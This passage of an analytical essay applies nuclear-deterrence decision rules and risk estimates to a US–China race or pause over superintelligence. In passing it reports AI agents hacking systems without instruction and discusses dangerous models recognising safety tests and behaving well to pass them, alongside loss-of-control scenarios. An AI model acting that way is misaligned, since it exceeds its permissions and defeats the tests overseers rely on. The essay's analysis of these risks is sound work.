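The result of another RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), depends on its assumptions. According to the paper's summary, a single round between the United States and China ends with each sabotaging the other, but adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore about the facts of the race as well as the mathematics.

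The strongest test would be how governments respond to a serious but survivable AI accident. Many people expect such an accident to bring rivals together, but Tan predicts that it would have little effect unless it led governments to penalise unsafe deployment or share the prize. Tan also predicts that it could speed up the race if each state trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. Roussel and colleagues would expect a mutual pause to become easier as governments came to see losing control as worse.

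The result could still be hard to interpret, because an accident might convince governments both that failure would be worse and that their systems were less likely to work. In Tan's model, the lowest prize worth racing for is the cost of deploying divided by the chance of safety. With a deployment cost of 10, a fall in that chance from 50 to 10 per cent would raise the lowest prize from 20 to 100, and some states might stop for that reason alone. The clearest evidence against Tan would be a pause that both countries kept for years while each still believed that winning would bring lasting dominance.

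Events so far fit several of the models. Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But governments that did not believe the warnings would also have accelerated. Roussel and colleagues point to growing public concern and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. Signing required little of those countries, and the leading ones went on building more capable systems.

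Leaders' statements suggest that they are not all playing the same game. Amodei's condition that a pause must also bind China fits a trust game. Trump's dismissal of the dangers better fits a prisoner's dilemma, or a belief that racing is best for the United States. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, but if only one government fears losing control of AI, a mutual pause may fail even though the danger is real and would affect both.

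Companies could test some of the other assumptions without waiting for an accident. They could record how long each safety measure delays a model and how many dangerous failures it prevents, which would show whether recklessness speeds up development as much as Roussel and colleagues assume. They could also watch how competitors respond when one company slows down. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in late 2026 was probably too short to reveal much about governments. But if rivals responded to longer and better-verified delays by slowing down too, it would be harder to argue that they will race whatever anyone else does.

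## Whether the probabilities can be estimated

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. They based this figure on surveys of AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. In an older survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. None of these numbers is the chance that a racing state loses control. The 38 to 51 per cent is a share of researchers, not a probability of disaster, and a bad outcome could be much milder than losing control.

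Any government that used such a model would also have to estimate the probabilities in it. Governments had the same difficulty with nuclear war, but they had more evidence.

### The chance of nuclear war

No nuclear power has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so there are no such failures of deterrence to count. Some analysts count near misses instead. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one officer on the Soviet submarine B-59 overruled another and stopped the crew from firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer almost set off a Soviet strike. A warning system once identified the moon as incoming Soviet missiles with more than 99 per cent confidence. The Strategist's *On the eve of destruction? (Part 2)* (2018) compares being reassured by such escapes to growing more confident at Russian roulette after surviving two pulls of the trigger. If leaders have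 a 10 per cent chance of mishandling each crisis, the cumulative chance of disaster passes 50 per cent at the seventh crisis.

It is hard to know how close a near miss came to war. The B-59 incident is evidence that a war could have started, but also that somebody was in a position to prevent it. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, and nobody can check that estimate. His fear of war also made him more cautious, which reduced the danger he was estimating.

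Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, wrote that 1 per cent a year "does not seem outlandish" as an estimate for the Cold War. He thought the true figure was higher during the Berlin and Cuban crises and probably lower by 1989, and he acknowledged that any estimate was a guess.

A second method breaks the path to war into steps and estimates each one. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, published a simple model of this kind in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban one, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. He gave such a crisis a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. The yearly risk from this route is then:

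Lowest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 per cent

Highest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent

Hellman's two uncertain steps each vary fivefold, so the highest figure is 25 times the lowest. A longer chain of steps would look more thorough but could produce a wider range. The method is still useful for identifying which steps matter and debating them separately.

Another way to estimate the probabilities is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 0.05 per cent a year, a twentieth of Rendall's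 figure. Part of the gap arises because the tournament's question excluded nuclear wars that kill fewer people, and because Rendall was estimating the danger during the Cold War. However, the superforecasters' success with short-term questions is limited evidence that they can forecast the rest of the century.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", as the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022). Snow was wrong, and Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons helped to keep the peace, later mocked the forecast. But a decade without nuclear war is consistent with a smaller risk. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of reaching 1970 without a nuclear war would have been about 90 per cent.

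Over a longer period, even a risk of that size becomes large. If the chance of war is p in every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1 per cent a year, the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent after 69 years and reaches about 63 per cent after a century. The table compares this with the two ends of Hellman's range.

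| Risk each year | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02%** | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| **0.5%** | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| **1%** | 39% | 63% | 99% |

Nye objects that the years are not independent, because the outcome of one human decision can change the odds on the next. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, when the Cuban crisis frightened the US and Soviet governments. A small accident might also lead governments to take precautions against a larger one.

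This is a good objection to the formula, but dependence between years does not by itself make the total probability much smaller. For example, all the danger might come from one crisis each decade, which has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, with no risk in the years between. The years are then far from independent, but the chance of war over a century is 65 per cent, about the same as before.

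The total stays low only if governments keep reducing the risk. Nye cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and falls each year to 80 per cent of what it was the year before, the yearly risks add up to:

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + ... = 5%

The chance of a nuclear war ever happening is then slightly under 5 per cent. Nye thinks people "can live moral lives with that probability".

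Rendall considers a 20 per cent reduction in the risk every year optimistic. He addresses his argument to people who think that conflict between states is permanent, and they have no reason to expect the risk to decline steadily at all. If the annual risk stops falling at 0.1 per cent, the chance of war over the next 500 years is still about 39 per cent. As long as some minimum risk remains in every peaceful year, whatever has happened before, war becomes nearly certain over a long enough time, even if the years are not independent.

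Rendall therefore concludes that deterrence will almost certainly fail if states keep nuclear weapons for hundreds or thousands of years and never reduce the yearly risk close enough to zero. He accepts that some new technology might make the weapons irrelevant first, and Nye thinks that in 8,000 years people may have more pressing concerns. Their recommendations are more similar than their arguments. Rendall does not recommend immediate disarmament, because a failed attempt could make a catastrophic war more likely. He wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each, while Nye wants to reduce the near-term risk and, eventually, the world's reliance on nuclear weapons.

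The peace since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, does provide some evidence about the risk. These are the chances of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war between the powers if the yearly risk had been constant:

| Risk each year | Chance of 77 years without war |
|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 93% |
| **1%** | 46% |
| **5%** | 2% |
| **10%** | 0.03% |

The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of 5 or 10 per cent a year. It is only weak evidence for 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent, because a peace this long is only about twice as likely at the lower figure. Over the next century, though, an annual risk of 1 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance of war, while 0.1 per cent implies about a 10 per cent chance. Rendall asks whether the risk over the previous half-century was 40 per cent or only 15, and answers that "we have no way to tell".

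Past peace is also a poor guide to future risk if conditions have changed. Rendall pointed to the decay of Russia's command systems after the Cold War and the prospect of new nuclear rivalries, neither of which would show up in an average over the past 77 years.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on the risk from AI. In 2023 the team questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. Some of them answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

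| What the question asked about | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future AI advances causing this outcome** | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| **Human inability to control advanced AI causing it** | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| **Future AI advances causing it within 100 years** | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. These means would have been a more natural source of support for Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent than the share of researchers who gave at least 10 per cent. But the average of a few people who expect disaster and many who think it unlikely may not be what many people in either group believe.

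The wording of the questions causes a more serious problem. Researchers who were asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10 per cent, while those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind gave 5 per cent. The first outcome is included in the second, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

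Grace and colleagues report a much larger effect from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers might be less suggestible, but forecasts about the technology also depend on wording. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median predicted date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of high-level machine intelligence.

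The estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered a nearly identical question in 2026 with a median in the 40 to 60 per cent range. It attributes the difference partly to who chooses to attend such an event, though AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023.

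Even specialists who consider the same question at the same time disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of that size.

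The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the same kind of catastrophe in May and June 2026 and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This time the experts gave one answer for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

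| The median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Separating the two worlds makes the estimates easier to use, because people can revise their view of how fast AI is advancing without re-estimating the danger in each world. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25 per cent chance and slow progress 75 per cent would put the danger by 2100 at 4 per cent. If new evidence reversed those odds, the figure would rise to 8 per cent.

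However, the panel's question does not exactly match loss of control. It includes catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, and it leaves out a future in which AI takes power permanently but kills few people.

Individual estimates vary even more. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99 per cent (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Yann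 LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks disaster from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some estimates cover only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They also cover different periods and assume different policies. But those differences can't explain the whole range from almost zero to almost certain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little familiarity with the central ideas of AI safety. This weakens the case for deferring to the average AI researcher, but it doesn't show that safety specialists are right, because people who already think the danger is great are more likely to specialise in it.

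### Why AI has no base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from the share of similar houses that burned down last year. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no base rate for its makers losing control of it.

People therefore rely on comparisons. New technologies have often caused alarm and none has yet wiped out humanity, which suggests a low risk, but humans have driven many less intelligent animals to extinction, usually without meaning to, which suggests a high one. Each comparison fits in some respects, and no one can tell from the historical record which resemblance matters more. Nuclear war has no base rate in the strict sense either, but analysts can study real crises, false alarms and weapons, and decades without a nuclear war rule out the highest estimates of its yearly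 probability. No similar record sets an upper limit on the risk from superintelligence.

It is not even clear how the risk from AI would accumulate. Most of it might come at one moment, when developers first build a system they could not stop. If they did so without disaster, later systems might help to keep people safe. Or each new generation of systems might bring its own danger, in which case a 2 per cent risk per generation would amount to a 33 per cent risk over 20 generations. Rendall and colleagues warn that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, just as the absence of nuclear war has led them to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

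Fearon has asked how anyone can define a superintelligence that is assumed to be something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have found viruses hard to imagine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a good reason not to assign an unfamiliar danger a probability of zero, but it does not help in choosing between 1 per cent and 50 per cent.

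Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts about catastrophe. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the problem on the equations of fluid flow.

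If the experts' 60 per cent had been spread evenly over the 15 years, the chance of success in the first year would have been only 4 per cent. One result cannot show that the whole panel was badly calibrated, but it suggests that many experts underestimated the speed of progress in at least this field. On the institute's own figures, faster progress means a higher risk of catastrophe, but the result does not show that the experts also underestimated how dangerous a given level of ability would be.

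### How far the evidence of 2026 should move an estimate

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without anyone telling them to. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Scribner links to a report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. These were real failures of control, but they were small and people could contain them.

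Bayes's rule gives a way to decide how much such evidence should count. One starts with the odds of disaster and multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence would be if disaster were coming than if it were not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if disaster is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent is giving odds of 1 to 9. If they think such incidents are twice as likely in a world where developers will eventually lose control than in one where they will not, seeing one should move their odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Someone who started at 1 per cent and updated by the same factor would move to about 2 per cent. The evidence raises both estimates but leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged.

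A ratio much greater than two is hard to justify. Early failures would be likely even if developers were going to learn how to control superintelligence, because engineers usually learn from failures. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Incidents with the same cause should also count for less than independent ones. But the incidents should greatly reduce anyone's confidence that AI agents will stay within their limits by default. Anyone whose low estimate depended on that belief should raise that estimate by much more than a factor of two.

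By the same rule, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise tests. Suppose that 99 per cent of safe models would pass a test but only 20 per cent of dangerous ones would. A pass would then reduce the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If dangerous models can usually tell they are being tested and behave well, so that 90 per cent of them pass, a pass reduces the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

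A failure would still be informative. In the second set of figures, 10 per cent of dangerous models fail and 1 per cent of safe ones do, so a failure would raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Developers who want to learn from their tests should therefore decide beforehand how they would respond to a failure, instead of looking for a harmless explanation afterwards.

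### A danger that physicists could calculate

The Manhattan Project dealt with one extinction risk very differently. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the heat from this fusion might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The physicists had no base rate either, since nobody had exploded an atomic bomb. But they knew the outcome depended on whether fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it.

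Hans Bethe soon concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. They assumed reaction rates that favoured ignition and compared the energy gained from fusion with the energy lost as radiation at different temperatures. The losses were always larger, by a factor of about 1.6 even in the worst case. That case required temperatures far higher than the bombs of the time could produce across a large enough volume of air. The physicists could therefore show that nitrogen would not burn fast enough to ignite the atmosphere without knowing its exact reaction rate.

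The surviving calculation gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a chance of disaster like the "three in a million" that Hendrycks and colleagues take as a standard for AI. That threshold, and the claim that the calculated risk fell just below it, come from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton in 1959. Bethe later rejected the story and said that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities, so it is doubtful that the scientists ever adopted such a limit.

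There was still a small chance that the physicists had made a mistake. In 1954, designers of an American hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. When a calculation rules something out, most of the remaining risk is that the calculation is wrong. It would be hard to show that even physicists as good as Bethe had less than a three-in-a-million chance of making such an error.

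AI developers have no comparable calculation. No known equation relates a training method to the goals a superintelligent system will have, and nobody knows which quantity would have to stay below which limit. Developers can measure how often today's models break rules, but a more capable model may behave differently. Better theory might make a calculation possible. Until then, a claim that the chance of losing control is below one in a million is no more trustworthy than a claim that disaster is certain.

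### Whether these numbers are probabilities

Some people conclude that the estimates mean very little. Shendruk complains that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific and makes a claim seem authoritative when there is no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

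The philosopher Jon Elster made a more general case in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979), which Rendall and colleagues cite. Elster thought one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would want to act on it. People can always produce a number when pressed, and the number may reflect the pressure more than any knowledge. On this view, a government that uses such numbers to calculate expected utility is only pretending to know the odds.

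Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, answer that a government cannot avoid relying on some probability, because it has to choose. Imagine that a precaution costs c and would completely remove a danger that would cost D. A government that cares about expected costs should refuse the precaution only if:

probability of disaster < c ÷ D

If the disaster would do 200 times as much harm as the precaution, refusing the precaution makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 per cent. Officials who say that the probability is unknowable and then refuse the precaution have acted as if they knew it was below that figure. The same argument applies to officials who accept the precaution because nobody can rule out disaster, since they have acted as if the probability were above 0.5 per cent.

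This is a strong reply to anyone who uses ignorance as an excuse for carrying on as before. But officials' refusal to take a precaution sets only an upper limit on the probability it implies, and an outsider can work out that limit only by knowing how bad the officials think the disaster would be. If they think it would be 20 times as bad as taking the precaution, the limit is 5 per cent. They may also have refused out of habit or because they never thought about the danger. Their refusal is not evidence that the risk was low.

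Elster and the Bayesians are partly answering different questions. Someone can sincerely believe that an event has a certain probability, and that number can still be a poor estimate. The usual test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events to which someone gives a 10 per cent chance should happen. This works for forecasters who answer hundreds of questions about next year's elections and prices. Nobody will ever have a long record of predicting human extinction, so the test can cover only related, less drastic events.

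In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, and the public put it at 35 per cent. It may become clear within some years which group was closest. That group's forecasts of larger risks would then deserve more attention, although people can be good at predicting accidents and still be wrong about superintelligence.

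For now, estimates of the probability of nuclear war and of an AI-caused catastrophe are both degrees of belief, but evidence constrains the nuclear ones more tightly. A government can also ask how high the risk would have to be before it changed course, which people can answer without agreeing on how high the risk is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached or passed the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI.

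## Applying the nuclear decision rules to AI

A government choosing between racing and pausing will not have agreed probabilities. It can still apply the nuclear decision rules to rough figures and check how much the figures would have to change to alter the recommended policy. The invented figures below give the chance that each policy ends in human extinction through loss of control, or in lasting domination by a rival, assuming that the two outcomes cannot both happen.

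| | Extinction | Rival domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| **Pause alone** | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| **Mutual pause** | 3% | 10% | 13% |

If one side pauses alone, the risk of extinction falls only a little, because its rival may continue and lose control of its own system. A mutual pause leaves some of both risks because one side may cheat. The table omits threatened sabotage because it would need another column for nuclear war.

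### What each rule recommends

Under Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, a government should choose the policy with the lowest total chance of disaster. That chance is 13 per cent for a mutual pause, 35 per cent for racing and 70 per cent for pausing alone. No government can bring about a mutual pause by itself, so if the rival refuses, a government that follows the principle should race.

Kavka meant the principle for people who can rank the probabilities but not measure them. From rankings alone, they can tell that a mutual pause is safer than racing, because it makes both disasters less likely, but not whether racing is safer than pausing alone. Extinction under racing is less likely than domination after a lone pause, which favours racing, but domination under racing is more likely than extinction after a lone pause, which favours pausing. McMahan raised the same difficulty about deterrence.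 Officials therefore have to judge whether a lone pause would raise the chance of domination by more than it lowered the chance of extinction. On these figures it would, raising the chance of domination by 40 percentage points and lowering the chance of extinction by 5.

The answer also depends on what they count as a disaster. If they thought their nuclear weapons would protect them from the worst consequences of losing the race, they might stop counting a rival's victory as one. Extinction would then be the only disaster left to avoid, and the principle would favour a unilateral pause over racing.

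Expected utility takes account of how bad each disaster is. Let domination have a cost of 1 and extinction a cost of k. The expected costs are:

Race: (0.15 × k) + 0.20

Pause alone: (0.10 × k) + 0.60

Mutual pause: (0.03 × k) + 0.10

The mutual pause has the lowest expected loss for any k. The break-even ratio between racing and pausing alone is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, so pausing alone is better only if extinction is more than eight times as bad as domination. If extinction is five times as bad, the expected loss is 0.95 for racing and 1.1 for pausing alone. If it is 20 times as bad, the losses are 3.2 and 2.6.

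People who give much weight to future generations will probably put the ratio well above eight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival gaining decisive power, but they leave this out of their payoffs and rank holding back while a rival races as the worst outcome. Someone who thinks extinction is 20 times as bad as domination should reverse that ranking if holding back makes extinction even a few percentage points less likely.

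Maximin does not favour any of the three policies, because extinction is the worst possible outcome of each. Comparing the second-worst outcomes does not help either, because domination is also possible under all three. In the nuclear case, the rule favoured disarmament because disarmament ruled out a two-sided war. If officials became certain that a mutual pause would prevent extinction, maximin would require them to accept one on almost any terms. It would no longer require this if they then conceded a one-in-a-million chance of successful cheating.

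McMahan's rule approves a policy that makes the worse disaster less likely, as long as it does not make the lesser disaster more likely by a significantly larger amount. The mutual pause easily passes this test, but a very long one might fail McMahan's other condition, that a policy's remaining bad effects must not outweigh the benefit. A unilateral pause fails the first test because it raises the chance of domination by eight times as much as it lowers the chance of extinction.

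Even if a lone pause fails McMahan's test, the rule does not recommend racing. It states when one policy is better than another, not when it is worse, so the pause could still be right if extinction is bad enough. McMahan also thought the rule was most convincing when the worse disaster was highly probable under the existing policy. In the nuclear case, a high risk of war under deterrence meant that disarmament could greatly reduce the risk. A lone pause could greatly reduce a high risk from an AI race only if it affected what the rival did.

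### Whether pausing alone makes extinction less likely

The comparison between racing and pausing alone is very sensitive to the 10 per cent in the table. Here are the results if it is higher or lower and everything else stays the same:

| Extinction after a lone pause | Either disaster after a lone pause | Break-even ratio against racing |
|---|---|---|
| **15%** | 75% | None, because racing is always better |
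| **10%** | 70% | 8 |
| **2%** | 62% | About 3.1 |

At 15 per cent, pausing unilaterally leaves the risk of extinction unchanged and triples the risk of domination. Even someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than domination should then race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes this situation, in which a state that waits faces as much danger from its rival's system as it would have faced from its own.

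At 2 per cent, a lone pause is worthwhile for anyone who thinks extinction is at least a little over three times as bad as domination. Kavka's principle still favours racing, because the total chance of disaster is 35 per cent with racing and 62 per cent with a lone pause. The pause probably still fails McMahan's test, since it raises the chance of domination by about three times as much as it lowers the chance of extinction.

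The main difference from the nuclear choice is that a state could not make the worst outcome less deadly by pausing AI development on its own. A state that gave up its nuclear weapons could no longer take part in a two-sided nuclear war, which by Lackey's estimate would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack. But a superintelligent system that escaped from a rival's laboratory could kill everyone just as surely as one that escaped at home, so a state that paused alone might still be destroyed.

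How much protection a lone pause gives therefore depends on how the rival responds. Suppose that the rival has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence, a one-in-eight chance of losing control if it does, and a six-in-seven chance of dominating if it keeps control. This produces the figures in the original table:

Extinction: 0.8 × 1/8 = 10 per cent

Domination: 0.8 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 60 per cent

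The risk of extinction could fall to 2 per cent in two ways. The rival might become much more careful but still build superintelligence, in which case the chance of domination would stay high or even rise. Or it might largely give up the attempt. If its chance of building superintelligence fell to 16 per cent, the chance of extinction would be 2 per cent and the chance of domination 12 per cent. Pausing alone would then carry a lower risk of both outcomes than racing, and Kavka's principle, McMahan's rule and expected utility would all support it. With these odds, the same holds whenever the rival's chance of building superintelligence is below about 27 per cent.

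A rival might slow down because it had been racing out of fear, or because it had been copying the leader and had less left to copy. But it might also speed up because it saw a chance to win. If its chance of losing control then rose from one in eight to nearly one in five, the risk of extinction would return to 15 per cent. Even a rival that behaved as before would close the gap, which would leave the pausing state less time for safety work if it later rejoined the race.

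*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the size of some of these effects. In its scenario, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops improving its AI, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research and then resumes, the chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if both race throughout. A mutual pause of the same length reduces the chance only slightly more, to 27 per cent.

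If better security halved the rate at which ideas spread, the leader could pause for about 15 months, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 18 per cent. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they give a reason to distinguish a short pause by a clear leader, which may keep its lead, from an open-ended pause, to which the 60 per cent risk of domination applies.

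The scenario also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. With that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent, but if the follower instead finishes its own project, with its own dangers, the chance is 79 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* acknowledges a similar limitation in its model, which ends when one state builds superintelligence even though the loser might go on to build its own.

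Some ways of slowing down unilaterally increase the danger. In the same scenario, a cap on the leader's monthly risk reduces the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. Making the leader do its research with older models raises the overall chance to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the later stages, when its systems are already very capable, so an unrestrained rival catches up at the most dangerous point. A state that intends to slow down unilaterally does better to do so early.

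### Restarting after a pause

The table treats each policy as a single choice, but a government can end a pause, whereas extinction is permanent. Suppose superintelligence carries either a 2 per cent or a 28 per cent risk of extinction, and the two are equally likely. Building it now then carries a 15 per cent risk. If both countries paused, found out which figure was right and built it only if the risk was 2 per cent, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 per cent. This reduction depends entirely on what researchers learn during the pause. If they learned nothing, the countries would face the same choice later.

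Reversibility also mattered in the nuclear debate. McMahan counted on the possibility of American rearmament to help deter blackmail and conventional attack. The possibility that a country could restart a paused AI programme should restrain a rival at least as well, because restarting is quicker than rearming.

This restraint weakens as computing power grows during the pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, but only 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two years. A leader that took six months to discover the cheating and restart would be in time if the cheating began after one year but too late if it began after two, even though its visible lead had not changed.

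The leader might also be unwilling to restart the race. At the start of the pause, a renewed race would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let the follower go ahead than race it, so the follower would have no reason to fear a restart. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race would be less dangerous. Kavka found much the same problem with the threat of nuclear retaliation.

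Governments may find it politically difficult to end a pause, or to start another. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an online essay, predicts that demands for regulation will grow as AI improves and suggests that they may come to include a permanent halt. Another essay, *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, summarises Carl Shulman's arguments that a pause would do more good close to AGI and that an early pause that achieved little would make later calls for one less persuasive. The essay counters that if the pause comes close to AGI, anyone who cheats has less work left to reach it.

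Reversibility is therefore a good reason to prefer pausing to building superintelligence at once, but a weaker reason to pause today. A government still some distance from superintelligence can keep working and stop later. But it may not recognise the right moment, or its rival may be too close behind for it to stop.

### The prize for winning

Kavka and McMahan could treat preserving the status quo as the good outcome, because a state kept its nuclear weapons to protect what it already had. Racing for superintelligence might also bring new benefits. A pause would delay medical advances, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI that did what people wanted could also greatly increase economic growth and improve decisions.

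Adding these benefits changes the calculation. Suppose that racing gives a 50 per cent chance of safe superintelligence, that neither kind of pause gives any, and that the prize is as good as domination is bad. The expected cost of racing falls by 0.5:

Race: (0.15 × k) − 0.30

Pausing alone is now better than racing only if extinction is more than 18 times as bad as domination, up from eight times. A mutual pause, which was previously better than racing at any ratio, is now better only if extinction is more than about 3.3 times as bad. Kavka's principle leaves out benefits, so its recommendation is unchanged. Leaving them out is harder to defend when they might include saving millions of lives.

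These assumptions count too heavily against a pause, though. A temporary pause would only delay the prize, and might make it more likely if researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely during it. Much of the prize also doesn't depend on who wins. A cure developed in China could save Americans if China shared or sold it. Only benefits the winner would keep for itself, such as military power, are a reason to be first.

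Restraint is still harder to sustain with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because the projects that create the danger are the same ones that governments hope will bring them wealth and power. Each success gives governments more to lose by stopping. No government expected a nuclear war to make its country rich, and leaders on both sides had strong reasons to keep the weapons unused.

### Robust satisficing

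In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, Ben-Haim uses the term "robust satisficing" for choosing the option that can survive the largest error in the estimates. To "satisfice" is to accept a good enough outcome instead of looking for the best one, so the planner must first decide what the worst tolerable outcome is.

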